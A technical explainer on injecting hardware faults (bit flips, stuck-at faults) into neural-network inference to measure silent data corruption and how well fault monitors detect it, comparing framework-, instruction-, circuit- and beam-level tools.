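# Fault injection into neural-network inference to measure detection of hardware faults

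## Hardware faults and neural-network inference

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt values inside a running computer and record what happens. They use it on neural networks to measure how often a hardware fault changes the network's answer and how many of those faults a monitor catches. A monitor is a check that runs alongside the network, such as a test that intermediate values stay within their usual bounds or a second run of the same computation.

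*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the harm a hardware fault can cause. An image classifier of the kind a self-driving car might use is given a picture of a truck. Without a fault, the network ranks "truck" first, and the car brakes. When a bit flips in the simulated hardware during the computation, the network ranks "bird" first, and the car may not brake in time. The program does not crash or display an error message.

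### What inference computes

Training fixes a network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Inference is the later phase, in which the finished network turns a new input into an answer. The work goes layer by layer. For each output value, a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

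The x's are values from the previous layer, the w's are weights, b is a constant and f is the activation function. The result y, called an activation, is an input to the next layer. In all four classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, f was ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Those networks also have pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small patch. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

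Hardware computes the sum as a series of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies one weight by one input and adds the product to a running total (the partial sum). Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* that most kinds of layer can be written as a matrix multiplication. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and special-purpose accelerators perform matrix multiplications very fast by carrying out many multiply-accumulates in parallel.

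### Where the values sit

In the accelerator design that Li and colleagues modelled, a weight starts in main memory, outside the accelerator. The accelerator copies it into a global buffer on the chip and from there into a small buffer inside one of many processing elements. Inside the element, the weight reaches a latch, a circuit that holds a value briefly, at the input of a multiplier. An adder then adds the product to a partial sum held in a register. The finished activation goes back to the global buffer for the next layer. Eyeriss, a published accelerator that they studied in detail, would have 1,344 processing elements at the 16-nanometre manufacturing size they assumed.

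How far the effects of a flipped bit spread depends on where the bit is stored. A flip in a latch corrupts one multiplication. A flip in the weight buffer corrupts every multiplication that uses the weight while it stays there, and one in main memory corrupts every inference until the weight is reloaded. Activations are stored for less time than weights. In Eyeriss, a bad value in the register for image data affects a single row of one layer's output, and a bad partial sum affects only the next addition.

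Engineers distinguish weight faults from activation faults. A weight fault corrupts a stored parameter and can persist over many inputs, while an activation fault corrupts an intermediate value and lasts for one inference. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of small accelerators for use outside data centres, attributes activation faults to noisy interconnects, voltage dips and electromagnetic interference, and weight faults to memory corruption, transmission noise or deliberate tampering.

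A GPU has a similar hierarchy under other names. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth main memory, a second-level cache shared by the whole chip, and processor blocks that each have their own first-level cache, scheduler and arithmetic units. Some of the arithmetic units are tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one step (4 by 4 on NVIDIA's Volta generation). The scheduler issues each instruction to 32 threads at once, so a scheduler fault can corrupt 32 results.

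Most memories on such a chip carry an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the hardware repair a flipped bit. On the GPUs that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested, the code covers the register file, shared memory and caches. It corrects one wrong bit in a word and detects two. It cannot detect or correct an error that arises in the arithmetic units or the scheduler, because the number is already wrong when it reaches memory.

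### Number formats

The effect of a flipped bit depends on how the hardware encodes the value. A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent gives the power of two, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, give the digits. For example, 6.5 is +1.625 × 2². An exponent whose bits are all ones represents either infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid operation such as zero divided by zero.

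A fixed-point number has no exponent, and the designer assigns a fixed number of bits to the whole part and to the fraction. In the version that Li and colleagues simulated, a result beyond the range saturates, meaning it is set to the largest or smallest value the format can hold. INT8, a simpler integer format, holds whole numbers from −128 to 127, and the software keeps a separate scale factor to convert them to real values. Accelerators in small devices typically work on such integers, according to *AFarePart*.

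| Format | Bits | Layout | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 mantissa | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 mantissa | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 mantissa | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Fixed point, wide range | 32 | 1 sign, 21 whole, 10 fraction | about 2.1 million |
| Fixed point, narrow range | 32 | 1 sign, 5 whole, 26 fraction | 32 |
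| INT8 | 8 | signed whole number | 128 × scale factor |

A flipped bit can produce an enormous error in a number format with a wide range. Integer and fixed-point formats also have no bit patterns for NaN or infinity, so a corrupted value always looks like a legitimate number. A fault can corrupt a value in a wider format than the one the network nominally uses. On the GPU that Tung and colleagues modelled, for example, the tensor cores add up 8-bit integer products in 32-bit integers and BF16 products in FP32.

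### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

A transient fault happens once and leaves the circuit intact. The standard example is a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower that disturbs a transistor. This can flip a memory cell, or send a current spike through a logic circuit and cause an error if a latch captures the spike. Engineers call the result a soft error, and rewriting the correct value removes it. Voltage noise and timing violations can also cause transient bit flips.

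Permanent faults come from physical defects caused by manufacturing variation or wear. The usual simplified model is the stuck-at fault, in which one node of the circuit stays at 0 or 1 regardless of the inputs. If the node is in a multiplier, every multiplication that needs the other value at that node can give a wrong result. Restarting the program does not remove the fault, so these errors can recur for as long as the chip is in service.

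Intermittent faults come and go, as a marginal circuit may fail only at certain temperatures, voltages or clock speeds, or only for certain data. Meta (2025) reports from its data centres that a device may fail its computational checks only after months of use. Similarly, ByteDance engineers report in *SDCs in the Wild* that corruption in 23 defective GPUs from a production cluster often began later, through ageing.

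Sources disagree about which kind of fault is more common. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues hold that radiation causes most errors in commercial devices. Meta reports soft-error bit flips at one fault per million devices and silent corruption, often from silicon defects, at about one per thousand. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so neither can be converted into failures per hour, and data-centre chips are a different population from the chips in cars. Even so, Meta's rate for silent corruption is about a thousand times its rate for soft errors, while much of the research on neural networks, including the 2017 study by Li and colleagues, injects only transient faults.

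### From a fault to an outcome

Engineers classify the effect of a fault by comparing the faulty execution with a golden run, the fault-free execution on the same input. For example, if a particle strikes a register while the network processes a picture of a truck, they compare that execution with a fault-free one on the same picture.

Suppose the register holds a partial sum whose final total is negative with or without the flip. ReLU turns the total into zero either way, so everything afterwards matches the golden run and the fault is masked. ECC can also make a flip harmless by repairing the bit before anything reads it. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that standardises data-centre hardware, lists this as a separate outcome, "corrected".

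If the register holds a memory address, the flip may make the program try to read memory it isn't allowed to access, and the program crashes. If it holds a loop counter, the program may never finish. The flip may also turn a partial sum into NaN. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so the final scores can become meaningless. All of these are detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs), meaning that the correct answer is lost but the failure is noticeable.

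In the remaining outcomes, nothing signals an error. If the output is wrong, this is a silent data corruption (SDC). Suppose the partial sum is slightly too high and the score for "truck" drops from 0.91 to 0.88. "Truck" still has the highest score and the car still brakes. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues call such an SDC tolerable. If the partial sum is enormous, it may swamp the correct values in later layers until "bird" has the highest score. This is a critical SDC, because it changes the decision taken from the output. For a network that locates objects in a scene, an SDC is critical if an object disappears from the output, changes class or is reported where there is none.

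Studies draw these boundaries differently. Li and colleagues tried four criteria: the top class differs from the golden run, the new top class was not among the golden run's top five, or the confidence score of the top class changes by more than 10% or by more than 20%. They settled on the first and called it "SDC", so their SDC rates are rates of critical SDC. Tung and colleagues compare output memory bit by bit and count any mismatch as an SDC. They include NaN because the hardware raised no exception, although a one-line software check would find it. The reported share of SDCs that a monitor caught can therefore cover quite different sets of faults in different campaigns.

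### Failure rates and diagnostic coverage

Safety engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. At its strictest level, ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls for fewer than 10 FIT from soft errors in the whole chip that runs a car's neural network. Ten FIT is one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. At that rate, a million cars that each drive an hour a day would have between three and four such failures a year.

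An unprotected accelerator can exceed this 10 FIT allowance several times over. Li and colleagues estimate a total of more than 150 FIT for ConvNet, a small five-layer classifier, running on Eyeriss with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, and about 3.2 FIT for the larger AlexNet. Even 3.2 FIT is uncomfortably high, because the accelerator is only a fraction of the chip and should get only a fraction of the allowance.

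Diagnostic coverage measures the detection of dangerous failures. SICK's *Diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry from a maker of industrial sensors, defines it as the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, defines it as the fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures that results from automatic diagnostic tests, according to Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*.

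Both definitions weight each failure by how often it happens. *Fault coverage*, as defined in Electropedia (2015), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the unweighted proportion of faults that can be detected under given conditions. The two measures can differ widely. If a chip has ten possible dangerous faults and a monitor detects nine of them, the fault coverage is 90%. But if the tenth fault causes half of all dangerous failures, the diagnostic coverage is 50%.

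### Why engineers inject faults

Measuring coverage by running the monitor on ordinary hardware until faults occur is impractical. At 3.2 FIT, a thousand accelerators running AlexNet continuously would produce one critical SDC about every 36 years on average. Distinguishing a monitor that catches 99% of critical SDCs from one that catches 95% would require at least a few hundred of them. Permanent defects are no easier to collect, because they occur in perhaps one device in a thousand and each defective device fails in its own way.

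Particle beams cause hardware faults much faster than natural radiation does. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed GPUs to neutron beams at two laboratories, in Britain and the United States, with a flux about eight orders of magnitude above the natural 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level. Their data correspond to more than 380,000 years of natural exposure. A beam strikes the whole device, as natural radiation does, but researchers see only the final output and cannot tell which circuit the neutron hit.

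Most campaigns therefore corrupt values in software or in a simulated circuit, where the engineer can choose where and when each fault occurs. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) describes injecting both transient and permanent faults into weights, activations and intermediate computations as common practice. Campaigns need many injections because most faults don't affect the network's output. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025), a retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues on the 2017 work, collects estimates from several campaigns with transient faults. The probability that an injected error reached the network's output ranged from about 0.1% to 1.6%.

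Suppose a team injects 100,000 faults, 1,000 of them change the network's decision, and the monitor flags 990 of those. The team reports that its monitor caught 99% of harmful faults. That figure measures how the monitor did against those thousand faults, in one network, on one set of inputs. A car maker wants to know what share of the dangerous failures of real chips on the road the monitor will catch. Estimating that share from the team's figure requires assumptions about which bits flip in real hardware, how many flip at once, how often each part of the chip fails, and which wrong outputs do harm.

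## Fault-injection tools and the level at which they act

The assumptions a team must make depend largely on where its tool injects faults. Some tools overwrite numbers in the software that runs the network, some change the results of individual machine instructions, and some flip signals in a simulated circuit. A particle beam disturbs the chip itself. *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection* (Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off for GPUs. Simulating the circuit gives realistic faults but can take months or years, while injecting faults in software is fast but reaches only the parts of the chip that a programmer can access.

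### Framework tensors

Most neural networks run inside a software framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which stores weights and activations in arrays called tensors. The simplest way to inject a fault is to change a number in one of these arrays. Ares was an early tool of this kind, as was TensorFI, which works on TensorFlow models. PyTorchFI does the same for PyTorch, and later tools have extended it or adopted its method.

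PyTorchFI injects faults into activations through hooks, which are functions that the user attaches to a layer and that PyTorch calls each time the layer runs. A forward hook runs after the layer has computed its output and can overwrite that output before the next layer reads it. A forward pre-hook runs just before the layer starts. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023) explain in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* that the tool needs hooks because activations don't exist until the network runs. Weights exist beforehand, so the tool can edit them directly.

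In outline, a campaign with one activation fault and one weight fault looks like this:

```
golden = [model(x) for x in images]      # fault-free runs

# Activation fault: lasts for one inference
def corrupt(layer, inputs, output):
    output[site] = flip_bit(output[site], bit)

hook = model.layer3.register_forward_hook(corrupt)
faulty = model(images[0])
hook.remove()
compare(faulty, golden[0])

# Weight fault: lasts until the weight is restored
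saved = model.layer3.weight[site]
model.layer3.weight[site] = flip_bit(saved, bit)
for i, x in enumerate(images):
    compare(model(x), golden[i])
model.layer3.weight[site] = saved
```

The comparison sorts each run into masked, tolerable SDC, critical SDC or DUE. If the team is testing a monitor, they also record whether the monitor raised an alarm. A range check can be a hook on the same layer as the injector. If the check runs before the injector, it examines the clean value, and the campaign records a miss that a real fault would not have caused.

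PyTorchALFI, which Gräfe and colleagues built on PyTorchFI at Intel Labs, is meant for campaigns with many faults. It generates the full list of faults before the first inference. Each activation fault is one column of a matrix, with entries for the image's place in its batch, the layer, the channel, up to three coordinates within the channel, and the bit to flip. The number of columns is the product of the number of images, passes through them, and faults per image.

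The tool saves this matrix to a file, so a team can inject the same faults into a network with and without protection. The tool can run the original, faulty and protected networks side by side on each image. A second file records every corrupted value before and after the change, and any NaN or infinity that appeared. With these two files, a team can trace a missed fault back to a single bit in a single image.

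*MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses PyTorch hooks but splits the injection into separate parts. A selector picks the positions in the tensor. A fixed position imitates a permanent fault, and random positions drawn at a chosen error rate imitate soft errors. An error model then changes the selected values, for example by flipping a bit, making a value stuck at zero or adding random noise. An optional quantizer converts the values to integers before the injection and back afterwards, so that a flip has the effect it would have on integer hardware. Observers compare internal values with those from a golden run and can count the activations the fault changed.

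Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a fault can occur at different steps of generation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) presents LLMFI, a tool that controls both when and where a fault occurs. It corrupts activations with a forward hook and weights with a forward pre-hook. The user can target a block of the network, a layer within the block or a single matrix multiplication within the layer.

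LLMFI divides inference into three stages:

- In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache, which it reads again for every later token.
- In the first-token stage, it processes the last prompt token and produces the first token of the answer.
- In the decode loop, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, each from the previous token and the cache.

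Ordinary inference produces the first token as part of prefill. LLMFI uses a separate pass for the first token because a prefill fault mainly corrupts the stored context, while a first-token fault directly affects the start of the answer. In a multiple-choice test, the first token is often the whole answer, and activation faults at that stage lowered accuracy on such tests the most.

LLMFI also forces greedy decoding, meaning that the model always outputs the token with the highest score. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so a faulty run could differ from the fault-free golden run even if the fault had no effect. However, the results apply only to greedy decoding. When a model samples its tokens, a fault can change the text by shifting the probabilities, even if the top-scoring token stays the same.

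LLMFI adds 10 to 15% to the run time. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a multiple-choice question took 780 to 840 milliseconds without LLMFI and 870 to 920 with it. Part of the increase comes from the extra first-token pass. For image networks, Huang, Liu and colleagues describe the time PyTorchFI adds per fault as negligible. The experiments still take a lot of computing time because they require many runs, and those with LLMFI took about 3,000 GPU-hours.

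Framework tools are fast because they don't model the hardware, but this also limits the faults they can inject. A hook can change a layer's inputs, weights or finished outputs, but not a partial sum during a matrix multiplication, a loop counter or a register that holds a memory address. A framework-level campaign therefore misses the crashes and hangs that such faults cause, although it can produce NaN values. The tools also don't track which values share a circuit. One defective multiplier in an accelerator may contribute to hundreds of activations, and a tool that picks activations at random will not reproduce that pattern.

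### Machine instructions

Before a GPU can run a layer, a compiler has to translate it into machine instructions. On NVIDIA GPUs, engineers read and modify these instructions in an assembly language called SASS. A typical arithmetic instruction reads two or three registers, performs one operation and writes the result to a destination register.

An instruction-level injector inserts a call to a small function right after the chosen instruction, a technique called instrumentation. The function overwrites the instruction's destination register, for example by flipping one of its 32 bits, and the program continues on the real GPU with the wrong value.

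*SASSIFI* (Hari, Tsai and colleagues, 2017) describes an NVIDIA tool of the same name. The tool first profiles a fault-free run, counting how often each kernel (a program that the GPU launches as a unit) and each type of instruction executes. It then uses those counts to pick random targets, such as the four-millionth floating-point instruction, together with a register and a bit. Finally, it runs the program once for each target, counting instructions until it reaches the target, where it injects the fault and lets the program finish. A run that takes more than three times as long as the fault-free one counts as a hang.

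SASSIFI can also inject faults that have no counterpart at the framework level. In one mode, it sends a correct result to the wrong register or memory address. In another, it imitates a particle strike on the register file by picking a random register at a random moment. If the program overwrites that register before reading it, the fault is masked and SASSIFI ends the run early.

The tool has practical drawbacks for neural networks. It adds instrumentation at compile time, but networks rely heavily on prebuilt libraries whose source code NVIDIA does not publish. It also instruments every instruction of the relevant types, which made programs run between 1.02 and 166 times slower. NVBitFI (Tsai, Hari and colleagues, 2021) instead modifies the machine code while the program runs, so it needs no source code, and it instruments only the kernels that will receive a fault.

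Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs*, list four ways NVBitFI can corrupt a register: flip one bit, flip two adjacent bits, replace the value with a random one, or set it to zero. When a Volta GPU computes in FP16 without its tensor cores, it packs two results into each 32-bit register, so replacing the register's contents with a random value usually corrupts both.

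One fault in a GPU's scheduler can corrupt a whole warp, the group of 32 threads that execute an instruction together. In a matrix multiplication, these threads compute different elements of the output. NVBitFI can't inject faults into the scheduler, but Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues extended it in their 2022 study to imitate the effect by overwriting a result in every thread of a warp with either random values or zeros. SASSIFI already offered warp-wide faults, but only on older GPUs.

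Permanent faults need a different procedure because the defect has to affect every instruction that uses the broken part. NVBitFI originally approximated this by flipping a random bit in every result of one instruction type. A real defect in a floating-point unit would affect all instruction types that use it, so Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues corrupt all of them. For a broken register, they specify the processor block, the thread, the register, the bit and whether the bit is stuck at 0 or 1. The tool then forces the bit to that value each time an instruction writes to the register. In tests on two small image classifiers, more than 60% of these register faults caused a crash or hang.

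Tools can also inject intermittent faults. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes an injector that flips bits in an input register just before a chosen instruction and restores the register just after it, so only that instruction uses the corrupted value. The user can switch the fault on and off while the program runs. The experiments concern training, but the same instrumentation works on inference.

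Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, adapted NVBitFI to language models. Their version can inject several faults in one run and lets the user fix the instruction type or bit position. It flips a bit in a register that an instruction reads, whereas NVBitFI by default corrupts the instruction's result. In one run, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, and later instructions spread the error. In another, a flip corrupted an address, so the GPU stored a correct number in the wrong place. Such address errors caused 11% of the 200 silent data corruptions (SDCs) they traced, and a framework tool that flips bits in weights or activations would not have produced them. Their main experiments, on six models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, took about 1,750 GPU-hours.

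SASS is specific to NVIDIA, so these tools can't compare chips from different makers. *BitIR* (2026) avoids this by injecting single-bit faults into the compiler's intermediate representation, the form a program takes before it is translated for a particular GPU, so the same logical fault can be tested on several makes of chip. However, the compiler assigns registers and makes other hardware-specific changes after this point, so the representation doesn't specify which physical register a value will occupy. Hari and colleagues prefer SASS for this reason.

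Even instruction-level tools cannot inject faults directly into much of the chip, because SASS has no names for the scheduler, the pipeline registers between processor stages or many internal buffers. A team can imitate a fault in one of these parts only if it already has evidence of how that fault changes an instruction's result.

### Simulated circuits

Such evidence can come from a simulation of the circuit. A register-transfer-level (RTL) description specifies every register in a chip and the logic that computes its next value at each clock tick. A simulator can flip any of these registers or hold any signal at 0 or 1. Engineers can also simulate individual logic gates, but according to Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, this takes weeks even for a small circuit, and no gate-level description of a GPU is public.

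Register-transfer-level (RTL) simulation is very slow. SASSIFI executes about 12 to 254 million warp instructions per second. GPGPU-Sim, which models a GPU's main components but not its exact circuits, executes at most 0.1 million on a single processor thread. Hari and colleagues put RTL-type simulators at 5,000 to 30,000 instructions per second.

These speeds are too low for a fault-injection campaign. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate that evaluating a single configuration of matrix multiplication by RTL simulation would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years. According to the 2021 study, injecting faults into the scheduler alone would take more than 720 hours on a 12-node server for LeNet, a very small network that reads handwritten digits.

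The 2021 study avoided this problem by combining two levels. It simulated single instructions instead of whole networks. It injected more than 1.5 million faults into an RTL model of a GPU while the model executed 12 common instructions and a small matrix multiplication, and recorded how each fault changed the result. It then used NVBitFI to inject those recorded changes into complete programs on a real GPU. This shortened the work from tens of years to tens of hours.

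The approach requires an RTL model that resembles the chip of interest. The paper uses FlexGripPlus, which copies NVIDIA's G80 design from 2006 and has no tensor cores. The paper argues that newer GPUs still contain schedulers and pipeline registers, but this doesn't guarantee that faults in those parts have the same effects.

For a custom accelerator, the designers have the RTL description and can simulate it directly. Many accelerators are systolic arrays, which are grids of processing elements that pass data to their neighbours at each clock tick. In *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators*, Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues (2023) built an array in which weights move from top to bottom and activations from left to right. Each element performs a multiply-accumulate on the two values it receives and passes them on. A stuck bit on a weight input therefore also corrupts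 the weights for the elements below it. Pappalardo and colleagues found that such faults did more harm the nearer they were to the top.

One injector simulates only one channel of one layer at the RTL level. It passes the faulty output to ordinary software, which computes the rest of the network more than 100 times faster than the simulator could. Each fault is defined by the processing element, the input (weight or activation), the bit and the value it is stuck at (0 or 1). A 28-by-28 array with 16-bit inputs has 28 × 28 × 2 × 16 × 2 = 50,176 possible faults. Testing 1,000 of them on the 10,000 images of a standard digit set requires 10 million runs, which would take about 115 days at one second per run.

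### Reconfigurable hardware and particle beams

Some accelerators run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the user can change by loading new data into its configuration memory. Flipping a bit in that memory changes the circuit itself, for example by altering a logic function or disconnecting a wire. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) flipped configuration bits to inject faults into AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit while it ran 14 image networks.

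AMD keeps the accelerator's design secret, so the team first used PyXEL to find the part of the configuration memory that the accelerator occupies. For each fault, they flipped a random bit in that region, loaded the altered configuration into the chip and ran the network. Inference runs at hardware speed, and the faults affect circuits that framework tools cannot reach. Not all of the results carry over to other chips, because a GPU, for example, has fixed circuits and therefore no configuration memory of this kind to corrupt.

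A particle beam can reach every circuit in its path. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept the error rate below one per 1,000 executions, so that two particles were unlikely to affect the same run. They tested each network for at least 24 hours, not counting set-up and crash recovery. A software watchdog restarted the program when it stopped responding, and a network-controlled switch cut and restored the computer's power when the operating system hung.

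Researchers can aim a neutron beam only roughly. One team testing two GPU models narrowed the beam to 2 centimetres to avoid the main memory chips on the older model. On the newer model, the memory was too close to the processor to avoid, so the team tested that GPU only with error-correcting code (ECC) switched on. A beam test also needs a finished chip and time at a specialised facility, and neutrons do not reproduce the ageing and manufacturing defects that cause many permanent faults.

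The table compares the tools by what they reach and what they cost in time.

| Tool or method | Level | What it can corrupt | What it can't reach | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorchFI, PyTorchALFI, MRFI | Framework | Weights and activations | Partial sums, addresses, control circuits | Negligible extra time for one fault (PyTorchFI) |
| LLMFI | Framework | Weights and activations at a chosen stage of text generation | Same as above | 10–15% extra |
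| SASSIFI | Instruction | Registers, stored values and addresses, in one thread or a warp | Closed libraries, newer GPUs, hidden circuits | 1.02 to 166 times normal |
| NVBitFI and its extensions | Instruction | Registers, including those in closed libraries | Scheduler and pipeline registers, except by imitation | Real GPU speed plus instrumentation |
| FlexGripPlus | RTL | Any register or signal in an old GPU design | Tensor cores and other newer parts | About 55 years for one matrix-multiplication evaluation |
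| Systolic-array injector | RTL and software | Inputs of processing elements | Faults outside the simulated channel | About 115 days for 1,000 faults on 10,000 images, at one second per run |
| PyXEL | FPGA hardware | Configuration memory | Physical defects, except by imitation | Real hardware speed plus reprogramming for each fault |
| Neutron beam | Physical chip | Any circuit in the beam | A chosen bit or moment; wear | At least 24 hours of testing per network |

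### The choices that define a fault model

Two teams can use the same tool on the same network and still inject very different faults, because each has to choose how many bits to corrupt, in which values and positions, and for how long. These choices determine which harmful faults the monitor is tested on, and so affect its measured recall.

The most common choice is to flip a single bit. Huang, Di and Li do this in their main experiments because not every GPU or on-chip circuit has full ECC protection, and because one bit is the smallest disturbance a fault can cause. This is reasonable for studying how errors spread, but less so for estimating failure rates, because ECC would correct a single flipped bit in protected memory before the network used it. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues note that single and double flips describe memory faults well, but that faults in arithmetic and control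 circuits can change a result in less obvious ways. The single-bit model is therefore most accurate for memory, where hardware protection is already strongest.

The choice between weights and activations also depends on the number format. A flip in an FP32 exponent can produce a value around 10³⁷, which an INT8 weight cannot hold. If a team tests a network in FP32 but the product will run it in INT8, a range check might catch many of these huge errors, and the measured recall would be a poor guide to recall in the product. MRFI includes a quantizer for this reason.

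A transient fault and a stuck-at fault can have different effects on the same bit. The INT8 value 5 is 00000101 in binary. A transient fault that flips the bit worth 64 turns it into 69. If that bit is stuck at 0 instead, 5 is unchanged, but 69 becomes 5. Unlike a flip, which always changes the stored value, a stuck-at fault changes only values that have the opposite bit in that position. But it has many chances to do so, since it acts on every value that passes through.

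PyTorchALFI lets the user specify the range of bit positions to flip, and for 32-bit numbers a range of 0 to 31 includes every bit. A team can save time by flipping only exponent bits, because more of those flips change the network's decision. However, the resulting SDC rate applies only to exponent bits. The monitor's measured recall also changes, because the campaign leaves out harmful faults in the sign and mantissa.

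The last choice is how long the fault persists. In PyTorchALFI, a weight fault can last for one image, one batch or a whole pass through the data. With 10,000 images and one fault at a time, changing the fault after every image tests 10,000 faults on one image each, while keeping it for the whole pass tests a single fault on all 10,000 images. For the same number of inferences, the first campaign covers many faults, while the second shows the effect of one fault in detail.

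A fault's label does not always tell you how long it lasts. Pappalardo and colleagues inject a stuck-at fault, which is permanent by definition, but only while their array computes the first layer. They point out that if the same array also computed the later layers, the fault would really be transient. Conversely, a particle strike on an FPGA's configuration memory is a soft error, but it can alter the circuit until something rewrites the bit, which may not happen until the next restart.

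## Why most flipped bits do nothing and a few change the answer

Whether a flipped bit changes a network's answer depends on how much the flip alters the stored number and how much of that error remains after the later layers.

### Working out a flip by hand

FP32 stores each exponent with 127 added to it. The value 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of that field gives 11111110, which is 254, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the top mantissa bit instead turns the 1.0 into 1.5, and the value becomes 0.75.

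Flipping the top exponent bit shrinks numbers of 2 or more, because that bit is already 1. For example, 3.0 is 1.5 × 2¹, and its exponent field holds 128 (10000000). The flip sets the field to zero, and the value drops to about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. For numbers from 1 up to but not including 2, the field holds 01111111, so the flip makes it all ones. This turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN.

FP16 has a shorter exponent, so the jump is smaller, and 0.5 becomes 32,768. In an 8-bit integer format with a step of 0.05, the hardware stores 0.5 as 10, or 00001010. Bit 6 is worth 64, so flipping it gives 74, which represents 3.7. This is about seven times the correct value, but still plausible.

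| Format | Correct value | Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 or BF16 | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP32 or BF16 | 0.5 | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| FP32 or BF16 | 0.5 | Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| FP32 or BF16 | 0.5 | Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| FP32 or BF16 | 3.0 | Top exponent bit | 6 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| FP16 | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| INT8, step 0.05 | 0.5 | Bit 7 (sign) | −5.9 |
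| INT8, step 0.05 | 0.5 | Bit 6 | 3.7 |
| INT8, step 0.05 | 0.5 | Bit 0 | 0.55 |

### Why one floating-point bit does most of the damage

Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and trained weights are nearly always that small. In *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020) counted the bits in the 11.69 million weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier. In every weight, the top exponent bit was 0 and the next was 1.

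A 0-to-1 flip in the top exponent bit multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸. A 1-to-0 flip in the next bit divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, which effectively removes it, and a network with millions of weights usually works without one of them. Huang, Siegel and Jiang found that accuracy collapsed when they introduced only 0-to-1 errors but hardly changed when they introduced only 1-to-0 errors.

The same team trained an algorithm to choose which bits to protect with an error-correcting code. In several layers it skipped the second and third exponent bits, which are nearly always 1, and chose the fourth to sixth. Those bits are less significant but more often 0, and flipping one from 0 to 1 still multiplies the weight by 65,536, 256 or 16, respectively.

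Activations vary more than weights. In the first layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, they range from about −692 to 663 without any fault, according to Li and colleagues. The top exponent bit of an activation of 600 is already 1, so flipping it reduces the value to almost zero, whereas the same flip would make a small activation extremely large.

Physical experiments produce the same extreme values. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports that electromagnetic pulses changed some stored FP32 weights, which normally lie between −1 and 1, to values beyond 10³⁰. One pulse turned about 1.3% of the weights in each block into NaN. In FP16, the NaN share was about a tenth of that. A pulse corrupts many bits together, so these percentages don't apply to single flips.

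### How integers spread the danger

In an integer, flipping bit k changes the stored number by exactly 2ᵏ, whatever the number was and whichever way the bit flips. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, use this to derive the expected error. If each bit of a B-bit weight flips independently with probability p, the variance of the error in that weight is

p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3

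The last factor is the sum of the squared bit values. For INT8 it is 1² + 2² + 4² + … + 128² = 21,845, and the sign bit alone accounts for three quarters of it. If one random bit flips, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 52 steps, or 2.6 with a step of 0.05. No single flip can change the weight by more than 6.4. The dangerous flips in INT8 are therefore in the top two or three of the eight bits, and each causes a moderate error, whereas in FP32 they are mostly in one bit of 32, which causes an enormous error.

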